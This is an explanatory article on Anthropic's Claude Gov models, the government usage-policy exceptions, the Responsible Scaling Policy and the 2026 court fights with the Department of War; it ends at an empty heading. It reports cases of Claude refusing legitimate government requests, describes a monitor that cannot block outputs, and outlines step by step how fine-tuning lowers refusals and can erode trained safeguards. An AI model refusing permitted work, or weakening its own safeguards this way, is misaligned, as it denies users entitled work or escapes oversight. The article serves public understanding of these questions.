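# Anthropic's Claude Gov models and its usage-policy exceptions for government agencies

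## What are Claude Gov and the usage-policy exceptions?

Anthropic, an American AI company, sells its Claude language models to consumers, businesses and governments. For some US government agencies, it has changed the contract, the model, or both. A *usage-policy exception* is a contract term, sometimes called an addendum, that loosens Anthropic's published rules for a named government customer. *Claude Gov* is a set of custom Claude models that Anthropic builds for US national security customers, who run them in classified environments. Anthropic announced the exceptions in June 2024 and Claude Gov in June 2025.

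Anthropic also has a voluntary framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which calls for testing its models for dangerous abilities and strengthening safeguards as those abilities grow. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether Anthropic applied the RSP to the government models, because the customers work in secret. Much of the public evidence comes from a lawsuit. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to lift its last two limits on military use, and the Department of War (the name the Department of Defense has used since September 2025) labeled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled mostly in its favor in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) ("the August 2026 order"). The order begins with a long statement of facts that neither side disputed, except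 where the judge noted otherwise. The facts about Claude Gov's safeguards rest on evidence that Anthropic filed and the government did not contest.

### Three layers of protection

Language models sometimes give answers their developers didn't intend, and the risk grows when a model acts with little supervision. The August 2026 order describes three protections against this in commercial Claude, some of which Claude Gov also has: training, real-time safeguards and a usage policy.

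Anthropic trains Claude to follow human values and intentions more reliably, and as a result the model declines some requests. These *refusals* are a trained tendency stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so they persist on whatever network the customer runs the model.

Real-time safeguards operate outside the model. In the commercial product, they can detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful as it happens, and in some cases they can intervene. A common tool is the *classifier*, a separate model that screens prompts or answers and can flag or block them. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor. According to the August 2026 order, the monitor records a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic cannot access the scores, and the monitor cannot block an answer or otherwise change the model's behavior.

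The remaining layer is the customer's promise to follow Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which applies to anyone who submits inputs to its products, including customers who reach Claude through a cloud provider. Among other things, the policy forbids them to design weapons, track people without their consent, pick out content for a government to censor, or break into computer systems without authorization. For ordinary customers, Anthropic's Safeguards Team monitors for violations and can warn, throttle, suspend or cut off a user. But according to the August 2026 order, the Department of War's version of the promise is a purely contractual limit, and Anthropic can neither enforce it by technical means nor directly see how the Department uses the model.

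The Usage Policy now provides for exceptions, so granting one does not breach it. Anthropic may tailor the restrictions to a government customer's public mission and legal authorities if it judges the contract and applicable safeguards adequate to mitigate the potential harms.

An exception changes only the contract, so a customer may have permission for a task that the model still declines or a classifier still blocks. In 2025, for example, a general commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, although nobody doubted that the agency had good reason to ask. Anthropic, by its own account in the case, then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the CDC's mission.

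Claude Gov also changes the first two layers, the model's own behavior and the safeguards around it. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) says the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information", and the limited monitor changes the safeguards. The contract is also looser, since by January 2026 the usage policy that the Department's platform partners had accepted contained fewer restrictions than the commercial one.

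Through its Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program, Anthropic may adjust its real-time safeguards for approved private customers whose legitimate work would otherwise be blocked. These programs relax the safeguards but don't change the Usage Policy, which is roughly the reverse of what a government exception does.

### Commercial Claude, Claude for Government and Claude Gov

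An agency that "uses Claude" may be using any of three things, and their names invite confusion.

An agency that uses Claude may be using the commercial models that businesses buy. Agencies can subscribe to Claude Enterprise or reach the models through Amazon's or Google's cloud. Anthropic (2025) announced in June of that year that Amazon's government cloud had approval to run Claude for FedRAMP High and for Impact Level 4 and 5 work. FedRAMP is the federal program that certifies the security of cloud services, and the Impact Levels are the Defense Department's security levels for them. The approvals cover sensitive but unclassified information. Anthropic's *Public Sector FAQs* (2026) explains that they apply to the cloud service and do not certify the model that runs on it. A FedRAMP approval therefore doesn't show how readily a model refuses requests or which safety tests it has been through.

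Claude for Government is a separate product for the same kind of sensitive, unclassified work. Anthropic's *Claude for government* describes a desktop application that connects to a dedicated environment inside the FedRAMP High boundary of Palantir, a data-analysis company with large defense contracts. Federal, state and local agencies can buy it, and so can contractors that support them. Its distinguishing feature is where it runs, since its models are Anthropic's latest commercial releases. In September 2026, for instance, FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* reported that the product had gained a frontier model that Amazon had offered in its own government cloud the week before.

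The Claude Gov models themselves differ from Anthropic's other models. Anthropic limits access to people who work in classified environments. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) cites a person familiar with the product who said the models could operate at the top secret level. The Department of War uses them through Anthropic's partners' platforms.

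Even the August 2026 order gets the names wrong in one place. It states that in August 2025 Anthropic and the General Services Administration (GSA), the agency that handles much federal purchasing, announced an agreement to deliver "Claude Gov" to all three branches of government. The announcement from GSA (2025) instead names Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government, which agencies could have for a nominal $1. Anthropic's *Offering expanded Claude access across all three branches of the U.S. government* (2025) names the same two products and describes Claude for Government as a tool for sensitive unclassified work. Read literally, the order would mean that Anthropic had offered Congress, the courts and every civilian department models with fewer refusals and a monitor that cannot block anything, when it had offered them ordinary Claude.

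The distinction between the products is less clear for classified work. A year before it announced Claude Gov, Anthropic put two ordinary models, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet, in Amazon's marketplace for the US intelligence agencies. By November 2026, Anthropic listed Claude for Government as "in pilot" for classified work. Teresa Carlson, the company's head of public sector, said at a conference in September that its Mythos and Opus models would become available "on the high side", meaning on classified systems, but it is unclear from FedScoop's account whether she meant custom versions. A report that an agency runs Claude on a classified network is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that the agency runs Claude Gov.

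### The Responsible Scaling Policy and its safety levels

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. The company's online change log, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), lists eight versions up to May 2026. No law requires Anthropic to have the policy, and the company can rewrite it, so any claim about whether a model complied has to specify the version.

Under the versions of the policy in force before February 2026, Anthropic must move to a stricter *AI Safety Level* (ASL), a tier of required safeguards, when a model reaches a *capability threshold*. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, such as being able to give serious help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. ASL-2 is the baseline, and Anthropic first activated the stricter ASL-3 in May 2025.

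Each tier has a *Deployment Standard*, which guards against misuse of a model by its users, and a *Security Standard*, which guards against theft of the model's weights. The two need separate treatment for a customer such as an intelligence agency, because a model on a well-protected network could meet much of the Security Standard while its users faced few checks.

In October 2024 Anthropic described the deployment safeguards it planned for ASL-3, in plans it called non-binding. The planned safeguards included controls on who gets what kind of access, classifiers that screen prompts and answers in real time, slower and more thorough monitoring after the fact, and a rapid response to jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model past its safeguards. They were mainly meant to prevent misuse connected with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

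Version 3.0, a comprehensive rewrite, took effect on February 24, 2026. It added Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out detailed safety goals, and Risk Reports, which are meant to quantify risk across all of Anthropic's deployed models.

When Anthropic announced the first exceptions, it limited them to models at ASL-2 under the RSP. A model's safety level therefore affected what an agency could do with it under contract, as well as which safeguards it required.

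### Timeline

| Date | Event | RSP version in force |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Anthropic announces the usage-policy exceptions | 1.0 |
| November 2024 | Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announce a partnership to supply Claude to US intelligence and defense agencies | 2.0 |
| March 2025 | The Department begins to use Claude Gov | 2.0; 2.1 from March 31 |
| May 2025 | Anthropic activates ASL-3 for the first time | 2.2 |
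| June 2025 | Anthropic announces Claude Gov to the public | 2.2 |
| February 24, 2026 | The rewritten RSP takes effect | 3.0 |
| February 27, 2026 | President Trump orders agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth directs the Department to designate the company a supply chain risk | 3.0 |
| August 27, 2026 | Judge Lin rules that the designation before her was unlawful | 3.3 or later |

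The Department had been using Claude Gov for about two months before any Claude model came under ASL-3, and for longer than that before the public heard of Claude Gov. Claude Gov is a series of models. A deployed model doesn't change, so Anthropic has to train a new model to replace it. The RSP may therefore have required different things of the March 2025 model than of its successors.

The break of February 2026 also gave the word "exception" a second meaning. The Department wanted permission for all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* calls these the "two exceptions" the company had requested, meaning uses excluded from an otherwise general permission. A usage-policy exception, by contrast,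 lets a customer do what the general rules forbid. Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* avoids the ambiguity by calling the military terms an addendum to the usage policy.

The litigation continued after Judge Lin's order. On September 25, 2026, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold a separate designation of Anthropic. That designation rests on a different statute. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, this statute defines a supply chain risk more broadly than the one Judge Lin applied. On October 13, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the full court, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November.

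When Anthropic announced Claude Gov, it said the models had undergone "the same rigorous safety testing" as all its other Claude models, but it published no results with the announcement. That leaves three questions about the models and their contracts. Did Anthropic evaluate the models for dangerous capabilities as the RSP required? Did it apply the safeguards that the RSP called for, given a monitor that cannot block anything and scores that the company cannot read? Did it make the disclosures the RSP committed it to, whether in a *system card* (the report a developer publishes at release on a model's tests and safety results) or in some other form?

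## What did the exceptions allow, and how did they change?

Anthropic's first exception, in June 2024, allowed only the analysis of foreign intelligence. By January 2026, its terms for the Department of War also allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Anthropic announced the 2024 terms on its website, but the later terms became public through an anonymous source and a lawsuit. The company's help page still describes terms close to those of 2024.

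### June 2024: foreign intelligence analysis

Anthropic's Usage Policy that took effect on June 6, 2024 forbids customers from tracking a person's location, emotional state or communications without consent. It gives facial recognition, predictive policing and "battlefield management applications" as examples. The policy has no rule specifically about intelligence agencies, but an analyst who gives Claude a foreign official's intercepted messages would presumably break the tracking rule, because the official hasn't consented.

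Other rules in the same policy covered weapons, hacking, misinformation and censorship. When Anthropic announced the censorship rule, it said the rule applied in every country where it permits its products. Local, state and national agencies could not use Claude for official law enforcement, except for back-office tasks such as accounting or summarizing documents, and for analyzing data to find missing people.

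Anthropic announced the exceptions the same month, for "carefully selected government agencies" that it did not name. Those agencies could use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis. Anthropic gave three examples: fighting human trafficking, spotting covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and giving early warning of military activity so that diplomats have time to prevent or deter it.

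The examples are all defensive, but the permission was broader. Analysis that warns of a foreign army's movements can also help plan an attack on that army, and the announcement does not define where analysis ends and military planning begins. Anthropic limited the permission by keeping its restrictions on disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations, along with the rest of its general policy.

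### How Anthropic chooses the agencies

The selection criteria are in Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026), a help-center page whose latest known version has the date March 16, 2026. Foreign intelligence analysis is still the only permitted use that the page names. In deciding whether to loosen its rules for an agency, Anthropic considers:

- how suitable its models are for the proposed use
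- the agency's legal authorities
- how willing the agency is to keep up a dialogue with Anthropic
- the safeguards against misuse and against mistakes
- how much independent and democratic oversight the agency and its use of AI are under, including legislation, regulation and other public commitments

Anthropic balances these factors and sets no minimum for any of them, so an agency with weak outside oversight could in principle qualify if it is strong on the others. The page doesn't name any agency that Anthropic has accepted or turned down.

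Because the final test is Anthropic's judgment, an outsider can argue that the company judged badly but would struggle to show that an exception broke the policy. The discretion also extends beyond intelligence work. The same clause appears in the June 2024 Usage Policy and would have let Anthropic loosen any of the rules from the start.

The page lists the same remaining bans as the 2024 announcement, plus one on domestic surveillance. This may not be a new restriction, because Anthropic offered the 2024 list as a set of examples and the general policy already forbade tracking people without their consent. By March 2026, Anthropic had been through two public disputes about surveillance, which gave it reason to state the ban explicitly.

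### September 2025: the dispute over law enforcement

The earlier of those disputes concerned federal law enforcement. The Semafor article *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* (Albergotti, 2025) cited two anonymous senior Trump administration officials. They said Anthropic had recently turned down requests from contractors working with federal law-enforcement agencies. The company would not make an exception for some tasks, including the surveillance of US citizens. Its limits affected the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Anthropic declined to comment, so the account of the refusals comes only from the officials.

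The officials worried that Anthropic enforced its rules selectively, according to its politics, and kept its terms vague so it could interpret them broadly. One objected that the company was passing moral judgment on how the agencies do their jobs. The officials also complained that in some cases Claude was the only top-tier model cleared for top secret work, which left contractors without an alternative.

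The complaint about vagueness is partly justified. As Albergotti pointed out, Anthropic did not define "domestic surveillance", whereas OpenAI's policy prohibited "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which left room for legal monitoring. The phrase "domestic surveillance" appears in neither the 2024 nor the 2026 version of Anthropic's general policy. The general rule protects any person, American or not. The distinction between domestic and foreign arises only because the exception permits foreign intelligence analysis and leaves the rest of the rule in place. The distinction is therefore hard to apply to an agency like the FBI, which investigates both crimes and foreign spies.

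The complaint about politics is weaker. Anthropic had banned most law-enforcement uses since at least June 2024, before the administration took office, and the officials gave no example of an agency that Anthropic had treated more favorably.

The underlying disagreement is about what a software vendor may control. Albergotti observed that an agency with a copy of Microsoft Office doesn't have to worry about which tasks it uses Excel for, while an agency that buys an AI subscription may find some uses off limits. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America* sided with the company, arguing that the issue is legal as well as moral, because American law enforcement has surveilled people without warrants before, and a company that refuses to take part also protects itself.

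A revised Usage Policy had taken effect on September 15, two days before the Semafor article. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) said the company had rewritten the law-enforcement rules for clarity without changing what they allowed. The policy still restricted surveillance, tracking, profiling and biometric monitoring, and still permitted back-office and some analytical work. If that is right, the agencies lost no permitted uses in September, but had asked for an exception and failed to get one.

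### October 2025: a plan to loosen the terms

Anthropic was more accommodating toward the military. In October 2025, Axios' *Anthropic plans national security expansion* reported four planned changes, based on one unnamed source. An Anthropic spokesperson did not respond to Axios.

The most consequential change would let customers such as the Defense Department use Claude Gov to carry out cyber operations with a "human in the loop", meaning that a person stays involved in the decisions. Until then, according to the source, they had used Claude only for tasks like analyzing cyber threats. Claude would also be able to make recommendations about foreign intelligence an agency had collected, whereas the existing exception allowed only analysis.

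The other two changes were milder. One would let customers generate content for military purposes, such as war-game scenarios and training materials for officers. This looks like a small step, since Anthropic had already promoted Claude to government agencies in June 2024 as a way to create realistic training scenarios. The other would give customers sandboxes, closed environments for exploring possible future uses, a practice Anthropic had previously restricted.

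The source said Anthropic could safely widen the permitted uses because models across the industry had become more capable and more reliable. Under the RSP, by contrast, greater capability is a reason for stricter safeguards. Both positions can be right, because a model may become more reliable at a task and more dangerous in the wrong hands at the same time. Still, Anthropic planned to loosen its military terms within months of activating ASL-3.

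The timing is also awkward for the cyber rules. The policy that took effect in September included a new section on attacks against computers and networks, which Anthropic added because of the growing risk of malware and large-scale abuse. A month later, Anthropic was reportedly preparing to let the military use Claude for similar operations.

### January 2026: the Department's terms

The August 2026 order confirms part of the plan. By January 2026, the terms the Department's platform partners had accepted permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and "certain intelligence collection". The order doesn't say when these permissions began. If Axios' source was right that cyber operations were still only planned in October, Anthropic began permitting them within about three months.

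The terms differ from the plan. The order lists offensive cyber operations without the condition that a human stay in the loop, so it is unclear whether the contract includes that condition. The order also lists intelligence collection, which goes beyond anything Axios reported, because the planned change dealt with intelligence an agency already had. It does not specify which kinds of collection qualify. Recommendations, war games and sandboxes are not on the list, but the list gives only examples, so their absence doesn't show that the terms forbade them.

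On February 26, 2026, the day before the break with the Department, Anthropic (2026) published a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that listed intelligence analysis, modeling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations as existing uses. Operational planning is hard to reconcile with the general policy's ban on battlefield management, which suggests that the Department's terms were looser on this point too.

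Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened the lawsuit in March, describes the terms more modestly. Its example of what the government addendum permits is the analysis of lawfully collected foreign intelligence, which is essentially the 2024 exception. A separate list of Claude's defense applications includes autonomously completing complex software projects for offensive and defensive cyber operations. This goes well beyond threat analysis, but it is compatible with a human in the loop, because a person could still decide whether to launch attack software that Claude wrote unsupervised.

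The two bans that Anthropic later refused to drop, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, were in the Department's terms throughout, and the government did not dispute this. In the complaint, Anthropic also asserts that its general Usage Policy has "by its terms" always prohibited both. Neither phrase appears in the June 2024 policy, but the assertion is a reasonable reading of its broad rules. The rule against tracking people without consent would cover mass surveillance, and the rules on violence and battlefield management would probably cover autonomous killing.

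Talks over new terms failed, so the January terms are the last known to have been in force. They may no longer apply to much. In February, Secretary Hegseth directed Anthropic to keep serving the Department for at most six months. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the September appeals ruling upheld the company's exclusion from military contracts.

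The table compares the four main accounts of the terms. "Not named" means the account does not mention the use, which the general policy may still forbid.

| Use | Anthropic, June 2024 | Axios, October 2025 | August 2026 order, on January 2026 | Anthropic's help page, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis of foreign intelligence | Allowed | Already allowed | Allowed | May be allowed |
| Recommendations about that intelligence | Not named | Planned | Not named | Not named |
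| Intelligence collection | Not named | Not named | Certain kinds allowed | Not named |
| Cyber operations | Malicious ones barred | Planned, with a human in the loop | Offensive ones allowed | Malicious ones barred |
| War games and military training content | Not named | Planned | Not named | Not named |
| Sandboxes for possible future uses | Not named | Planned | Not named | Not named |
| Weapons | Design or use barred | Not named | Lethal autonomous warfare barred | Design or use barred |
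| Surveillance at home | Not named | Not named | Mass surveillance of Americans barred | Domestic surveillance barred |

### Does the public page conflict with the contract?

Anthropic says on the help page that it may allow foreign intelligence analysis, but that "all other use restrictions" remain, including those on malicious cyber operations. The Department's terms already allowed offensive cyber operations two months before the date on that page.

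The word "malicious" doesn't reconcile them, because Anthropic's published rules depend on whether the system's owner consents, even if US law authorizes the operation and it isn't malicious in the ordinary sense. The help page refers the reader back to the Usage Policy. In the current version, Anthropic forbids customers to exploit vulnerabilities, gain access or install interception tools without the owner's authorization. When it announced the August 2025 update, Anthropic called the forbidden activities malicious and gave finding vulnerabilities with the owner's consent as an example of what it still supported. An offensive operation almost always targets a system whose owner has not consented, so the Department needed an exception even for lawful operations against foreign adversaries.

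There is a better defense of the page, based on its wording. Anthropic introduces foreign intelligence analysis with "for example", right after saying it may tailor restrictions for any government customer. The sentence about the remaining bans could then describe only that example, and other contracts could allow more. The page also covers only models at ASL-2, so it might not apply to a contract for a more capable model. Either reading would make the page accurate, but someone who read it to learn what the military could do with Claude would still conclude that Anthropic ruled out cyberattacks.

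Intelligence collection is harder to explain away because there is no qualifier like "malicious" whose meaning could be disputed. The page mentions only analysis, and the general policy forbids monitoring people's communications without their consent. A contract that permits some collection has therefore loosened a rule that the page appears to leave in place.

The bans on surveillance and weapons may differ as well. The page rules out domestic surveillance, while the order describes a ban on mass surveillance of Americans. Monitoring a single American suspect under a warrant would be domestic surveillance but not mass surveillance. In a March 2026 statement, Anthropic said it objected to "mass domestic surveillance". The page's ban on the design or use of weapons is also much broader than the order's ban on lethal autonomous warfare. The complaint cites a February 2026 NBC News report that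 Anthropic said the military could use its systems for missile defense. That is hard to reconcile with a complete ban on the use of weapons, although it may have been an offer in the negotiations. The Department's terms may also have kept wider bans that did not need to be mentioned in the order.

The help page therefore shows what Anthropic chose to disclose about its exceptions, but it is a poor guide to what any particular agency could do.

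### The 2026 Usage Policy

Anthropic announced a new version of the general policy on October 8, 2026, effective November 12, according to *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), an article by the law firm Marks & Clerk. The clause on government contracts has the same wording as in June 2024, so it still doesn't list the uses that Anthropic may allow.

The rules that an exception would have to loosen are now more detailed. Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* notes that the weapons rule explicitly covers guidance and control software and the arming of drones. The policy also names targeting and fire-control software. The surveillance rule now extends to tracking people through "analysis of previously collected data", which describes much of an intelligence analyst's work. This removes most of the doubt about whether such work needs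 an exception.

The 2024 policy banned police use of Claude except for listed exemptions, while the current policy allows any police use that it doesn't prohibit. Agencies may use Claude for legal research and analysis, but not to make or suggest decisions about whom to investigate, charge, arrest or sentence, or to monitor people in an investigation. Some of the prohibitions are broad, including one on any law-enforcement application that impairs civil liberties.

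The 2026 policy gives civilian agencies new duties by adding public benefits and immigration to the areas where sensitive advice and decisions require human review. The 2024 policy's list already included areas such as law, health care and housing. If an agency uses Claude to recommend the outcome of an asylum case, a qualified person with the authority to change the recommendation must review it first, and the agency must tell the applicant that it used AI. Where the law allows, an agency can skip the human review when it grants or continues a benefit.

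These general rules apply to a growing number of public bodies. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* reported a new agreement with the GSA, announced on October 27, that extends discounted access to state, local, tribal and territorial governments. Anthropic says around 500 government organizations in the United States use Claude, a figure that Business Today notes has not been independently verified. The agreement covers price and access, so an agency that wants looser rules still needs Anthropic to grant an exception. The help page on how to qualify for one is about eight months older than the current policy.

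## How do Claude Gov models differ from ordinary Claude?

Anthropic trains Claude Gov models further for national security work, so that they refuse less and read intelligence material better than ordinary Claude. It then hands each model to the customer and loses access to it. Anthropic has described both differences in general terms but has published no measurements of how the models behave.

### The announced differences

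In its June 2025 announcement, Anthropic lists four ways in which the models perform better on government work:

- They refuse less when they handle classified material.
- They have a better grasp of intelligence and defense documents.
- They are more proficient in languages and dialects that matter to national security.
- They are better at interpreting complex cybersecurity data for intelligence analysis.

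Only one of these four differences is about refusals. The others are abilities, though they may affect refusals too. An ordinary model might treat a page marked secret as a leak, while a model that can recognize a routine intelligence report has less reason to be cautious. Anthropic doesn't name the languages or give a test score for any of the four.

Anthropic says it built the Claude Gov models based on direct feedback from government customers. It suggests using them for strategic planning, operational support, intelligence analysis and threat assessment.

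In its March 2026 complaint, Anthropic mentions a "custom fine-tuned version of Claude developed for classified networks". Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a much smaller, more specialized set of examples. Anthropic also says in the complaint that Claude Gov is less likely to refuse requests about classified documents, military operations or threat analysis that would be off limits to civilians.

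The longer list may describe newer models, or it may describe the 2025 models more fully. Anthropic also had a reason to stress the point, since it was arguing in court that it had accommodated the military. The claim is still plausible, because a model that refused to help with military operations would have been little use for the operational support Anthropic was already advertising in 2025.

Because Claude Gov refuses less than ordinary Claude, it could readily help an officer with a military task at which nobody has checked its reliability. According to the complaint, Anthropic did not develop Claude or Claude Gov for lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight, and has not trained or tested Claude for it.

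### Has Claude Gov refused government requests?

In its September 2026 ruling, the D.C. Circuit found that restrictions Anthropic had built into Claude had "on more than one occasion" stopped it from doing what government users asked. This finding is about Claude and government users in general, so it is compatible with the claim that Claude Gov refuses less. In the best-known case, the CDC was using a commercial model.

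The other refusals may also predate the custom models. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that the appeals record describes refusals of requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. It then mentions Claude Gov as Anthropic's way of handling more national security work. PJ Media is an opinion site, and its article names the dissenting judge as the author of the majority opinion, so its account may be unreliable. Still, the requests it describes are close to the subjects on which Anthropic says Claude Gov refuses less. Most likely, agencies ran into refusals with ordinary Claude, complained, and got a model trained to avoid them.

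Anthropic later resolved the problems the court cited, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Judge Lin recorded as undisputed that, outside the negotiations over usage restrictions, Anthropic had heard only positive feedback from its government customers about Claude's performance. None of the known refusals clearly came from a Claude Gov model, but a refusal on a classified network could easily stay secret.

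### How further training lowers refusals

Anthropic has not explained how it fine-tuned Claude Gov, but the general technique is well understood. A language model has no fixed list of forbidden requests. It writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. The same prompt can produce two different answers, as Anthropic points out in its complaint. A refusal is one possible answer, and earlier training has made it more likely for some prompts than for others.

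A developer who wants fewer refusals of a certain kind could proceed as follows:

1. Collect prompts that the model refuses but should answer, such as a request to summarize an intercepted message about a planned attack.
2. Write a good answer to each one, or have people choose the best of several answers that the model produced.
3. Measure how probable the model considers the good answer. For a prompt *x* and an answer with tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, this is *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) × *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × …, where each term is the probability of the next token given everything before it.
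4. Adjust the model's weights slightly to make that probability higher. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so as the good answer becomes more likely, the alternatives, including refusals, become less likely overall.
5. Repeat this over many examples. The same weights handle every prompt, so the model also becomes more willing to answer similar prompts that were not in the training set.
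6. Test the result on new prompts, including some that the model ought to refuse, and add examples of proper refusals if it has become too compliant.

The claim that Claude Gov "refuses less" means that it refuses less often, so an occasional refusal would not disprove it. For example, if a model refused 40% of a certain kind of intelligence prompt and fine-tuning lowered this to 5%, an analyst who sent 1,000 such prompts would get about 50 refusals instead of 400.

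Fine-tuning is useful because its effects spread to similar prompts, and nobody can write an example for every request an analyst might make. The main risk is that they also spread in ways the developer didn't intend. A model that has learned to discuss attacks with intelligence analysts may become more willing to help someone plan one. According to the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic has disabled Claude from tasks such as making biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. If Anthropic did this by training, later fine-tuning on other subjects could weaken the effect, and Anthropic would have to test the model again to find out.

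Taking away an outside filter, such as a classifier that blocks certain prompts, can also make a product more permissive. The effects are quite different:

| | Further training | Removing an outside filter |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The model's weights | The software around the model |
| Effect on trained refusals | They become rarer | None |
| Precision | Can spread to requests that nobody trained on | Affects only what the filter blocked |
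| Where it takes effect | Wherever that model runs | Only where the operator removes the filter |
| How to reverse it | Train or install another model | Switch the filter back on |

Ordinary Claude would still refuse some requests if an agency removed every filter, because those refusals are trained into the model. A strict filter around Claude Gov could also block some of the answers that Anthropic trained the model to give.

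According to National Law Review, the D.C. Circuit held that training restrictions into Claude counts as "manipulating" the product's design under the statute at issue, even without bad intent. Anthropic had trained Claude Gov to be more helpful to the government, but it still decided what the model would refuse, and the Department could not switch that training off.

### Does Claude's constitution apply?

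Part of Claude's ordinary training is based on a *constitution*, a document that sets out the values and character Anthropic wants the model to have. The D.C. Circuit's opinion quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, as saying that this training teaches Claude to weigh helpfulness against avoiding harm and to respect values such as privacy and political freedom. It also quotes Dario Amodei as saying that training on broad principles gives Claude an identity and a personality.

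The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 appears to cover only its general-access models, which would exclude Claude Gov. This matters most for surveillance, because a model trained to respect privacy might hesitate to compile a file on someone from intercepted messages, which is close to what an intelligence agency wants it to do.

Claude Gov may still have those values. If Anthropic made it by fine-tuning a commercial model, it would keep what that model learned, except where the further training changed it. The constitution's scope is therefore better evidence of what Anthropic has promised than of how Claude Gov behaves. Critics can compare a general-access model's answers with the published constitution and argue that the model fell short, but Anthropic isn't known to have published a comparable text for Claude Gov.

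The Department had been using Claude Gov for about ten months when Anthropic published the January 2026 constitution, so Anthropic almost certainly trained the earliest of these models on something else. The D.C. Circuit's description of Claude's values may therefore be accurate for the commercial models but only partly accurate for those on the Department's classified networks.

### What is not public

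Anthropic has not announced which models Claude Gov is based on. *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, summarizes a sworn declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy in Anthropic's case. According to the post, Anthropic fine-tuned Claude Sonnet, its mid-sized model, for the classified environment. Anthropic has released many versions of Sonnet, which differ greatly in ability. Without the version number, outsiders can't use the base model's published test results as a starting point for judging Claude Gov.

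The training data is also unknown. "Direct feedback" from agencies could mean a list of complaints, a set of realistic but invented documents, or actual classified files. According to the August 2026 order, Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and the complaint says its staff hold clearances for classified work. These clearances make it possible that Anthropic trained on classified files, but they don't show that it did. If it did, the weights might need protection as classified material, because models can memorize parts of their training data.

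There are no public refusal rates for Claude Gov, or for an ordinary model on the same prompts. A useful comparison would test both models on requests they should answer and requests they should decline, because "refuse less" could apply to either kind. Fewer refusals of the first kind would be the improvement Anthropic advertised, while fewer of the second would mean the fine-tuning had also removed some protection.

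Anthropic could have run such a test before delivery. It couldn't easily measure refusals in actual use, because it doesn't see the prompts. The Department or its contractors would have to count the refusals.

### Delivery and static deployment

When a company uses Claude over the internet, Anthropic or a cloud provider runs the model. When the Department of War uses Claude Gov, Anthropic's role in deployment is limited to providing the model to the Department or to a primary defense contractor, according to the August 2026 order. The cloud providers and the Department then test it before anyone uses it operationally. Anthropic doesn't supervise those tests, but it responds to feedback and requests.

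Once the model is deployed, its weights stay the same however many documents analysts give it, so it doesn't learn from its work or gradually change its behavior. Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down the model, or see what users ask it. The company also cannot patch it like ordinary software. Any replacement is a new model, which goes through another round of testing.

In a March 2026 memorandum, Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, wrote that Anthropic might disable the model or change its behavior during a military operation. He also warned that Claude could "drift", or degrade, as Anthropic introduced new data. Judge Lin found nothing in the government's record to explain how Anthropic could do any of this. Anthropic submitted evidence that it lacked the access to do so. The government offered nothing to rebut that evidence and had backed away from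 the claim by August.

Michael's argument was stronger when he called the model a "black box" that might contain hidden biases. Freezing a model doesn't reveal flaws from its training, which can be there from the day it arrives. Judge Lin answered that the Department could test for such flaws beforehand, and that it had conceded Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other company's model.

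The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result. For the majority, it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The court did not find that Anthropic could access a deployed model, a claim the government had dropped there too, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On Judge Lin's account, an update to Claude Gov is a whole new model, which the Department can test and decline to install. Anthropic therefore influences the Department's systems through what it trains into each model before delivery. The majority considered that influence a risk, but Judge Lin did not think it made Anthropic a saboteur.

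Static deployment protects the customer from a vendor that changes its mind, but it also delays corrections. Anthropic cannot retrain a delivered copy of Claude Gov if users find that it refuses a legitimate kind of request, or if Anthropic discovers that it helps too readily with something dangerous. Anthropic can warn the Department and offer a replacement, but the old model keeps running until the Department or its contractor removes it.

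### The Department's phase-out

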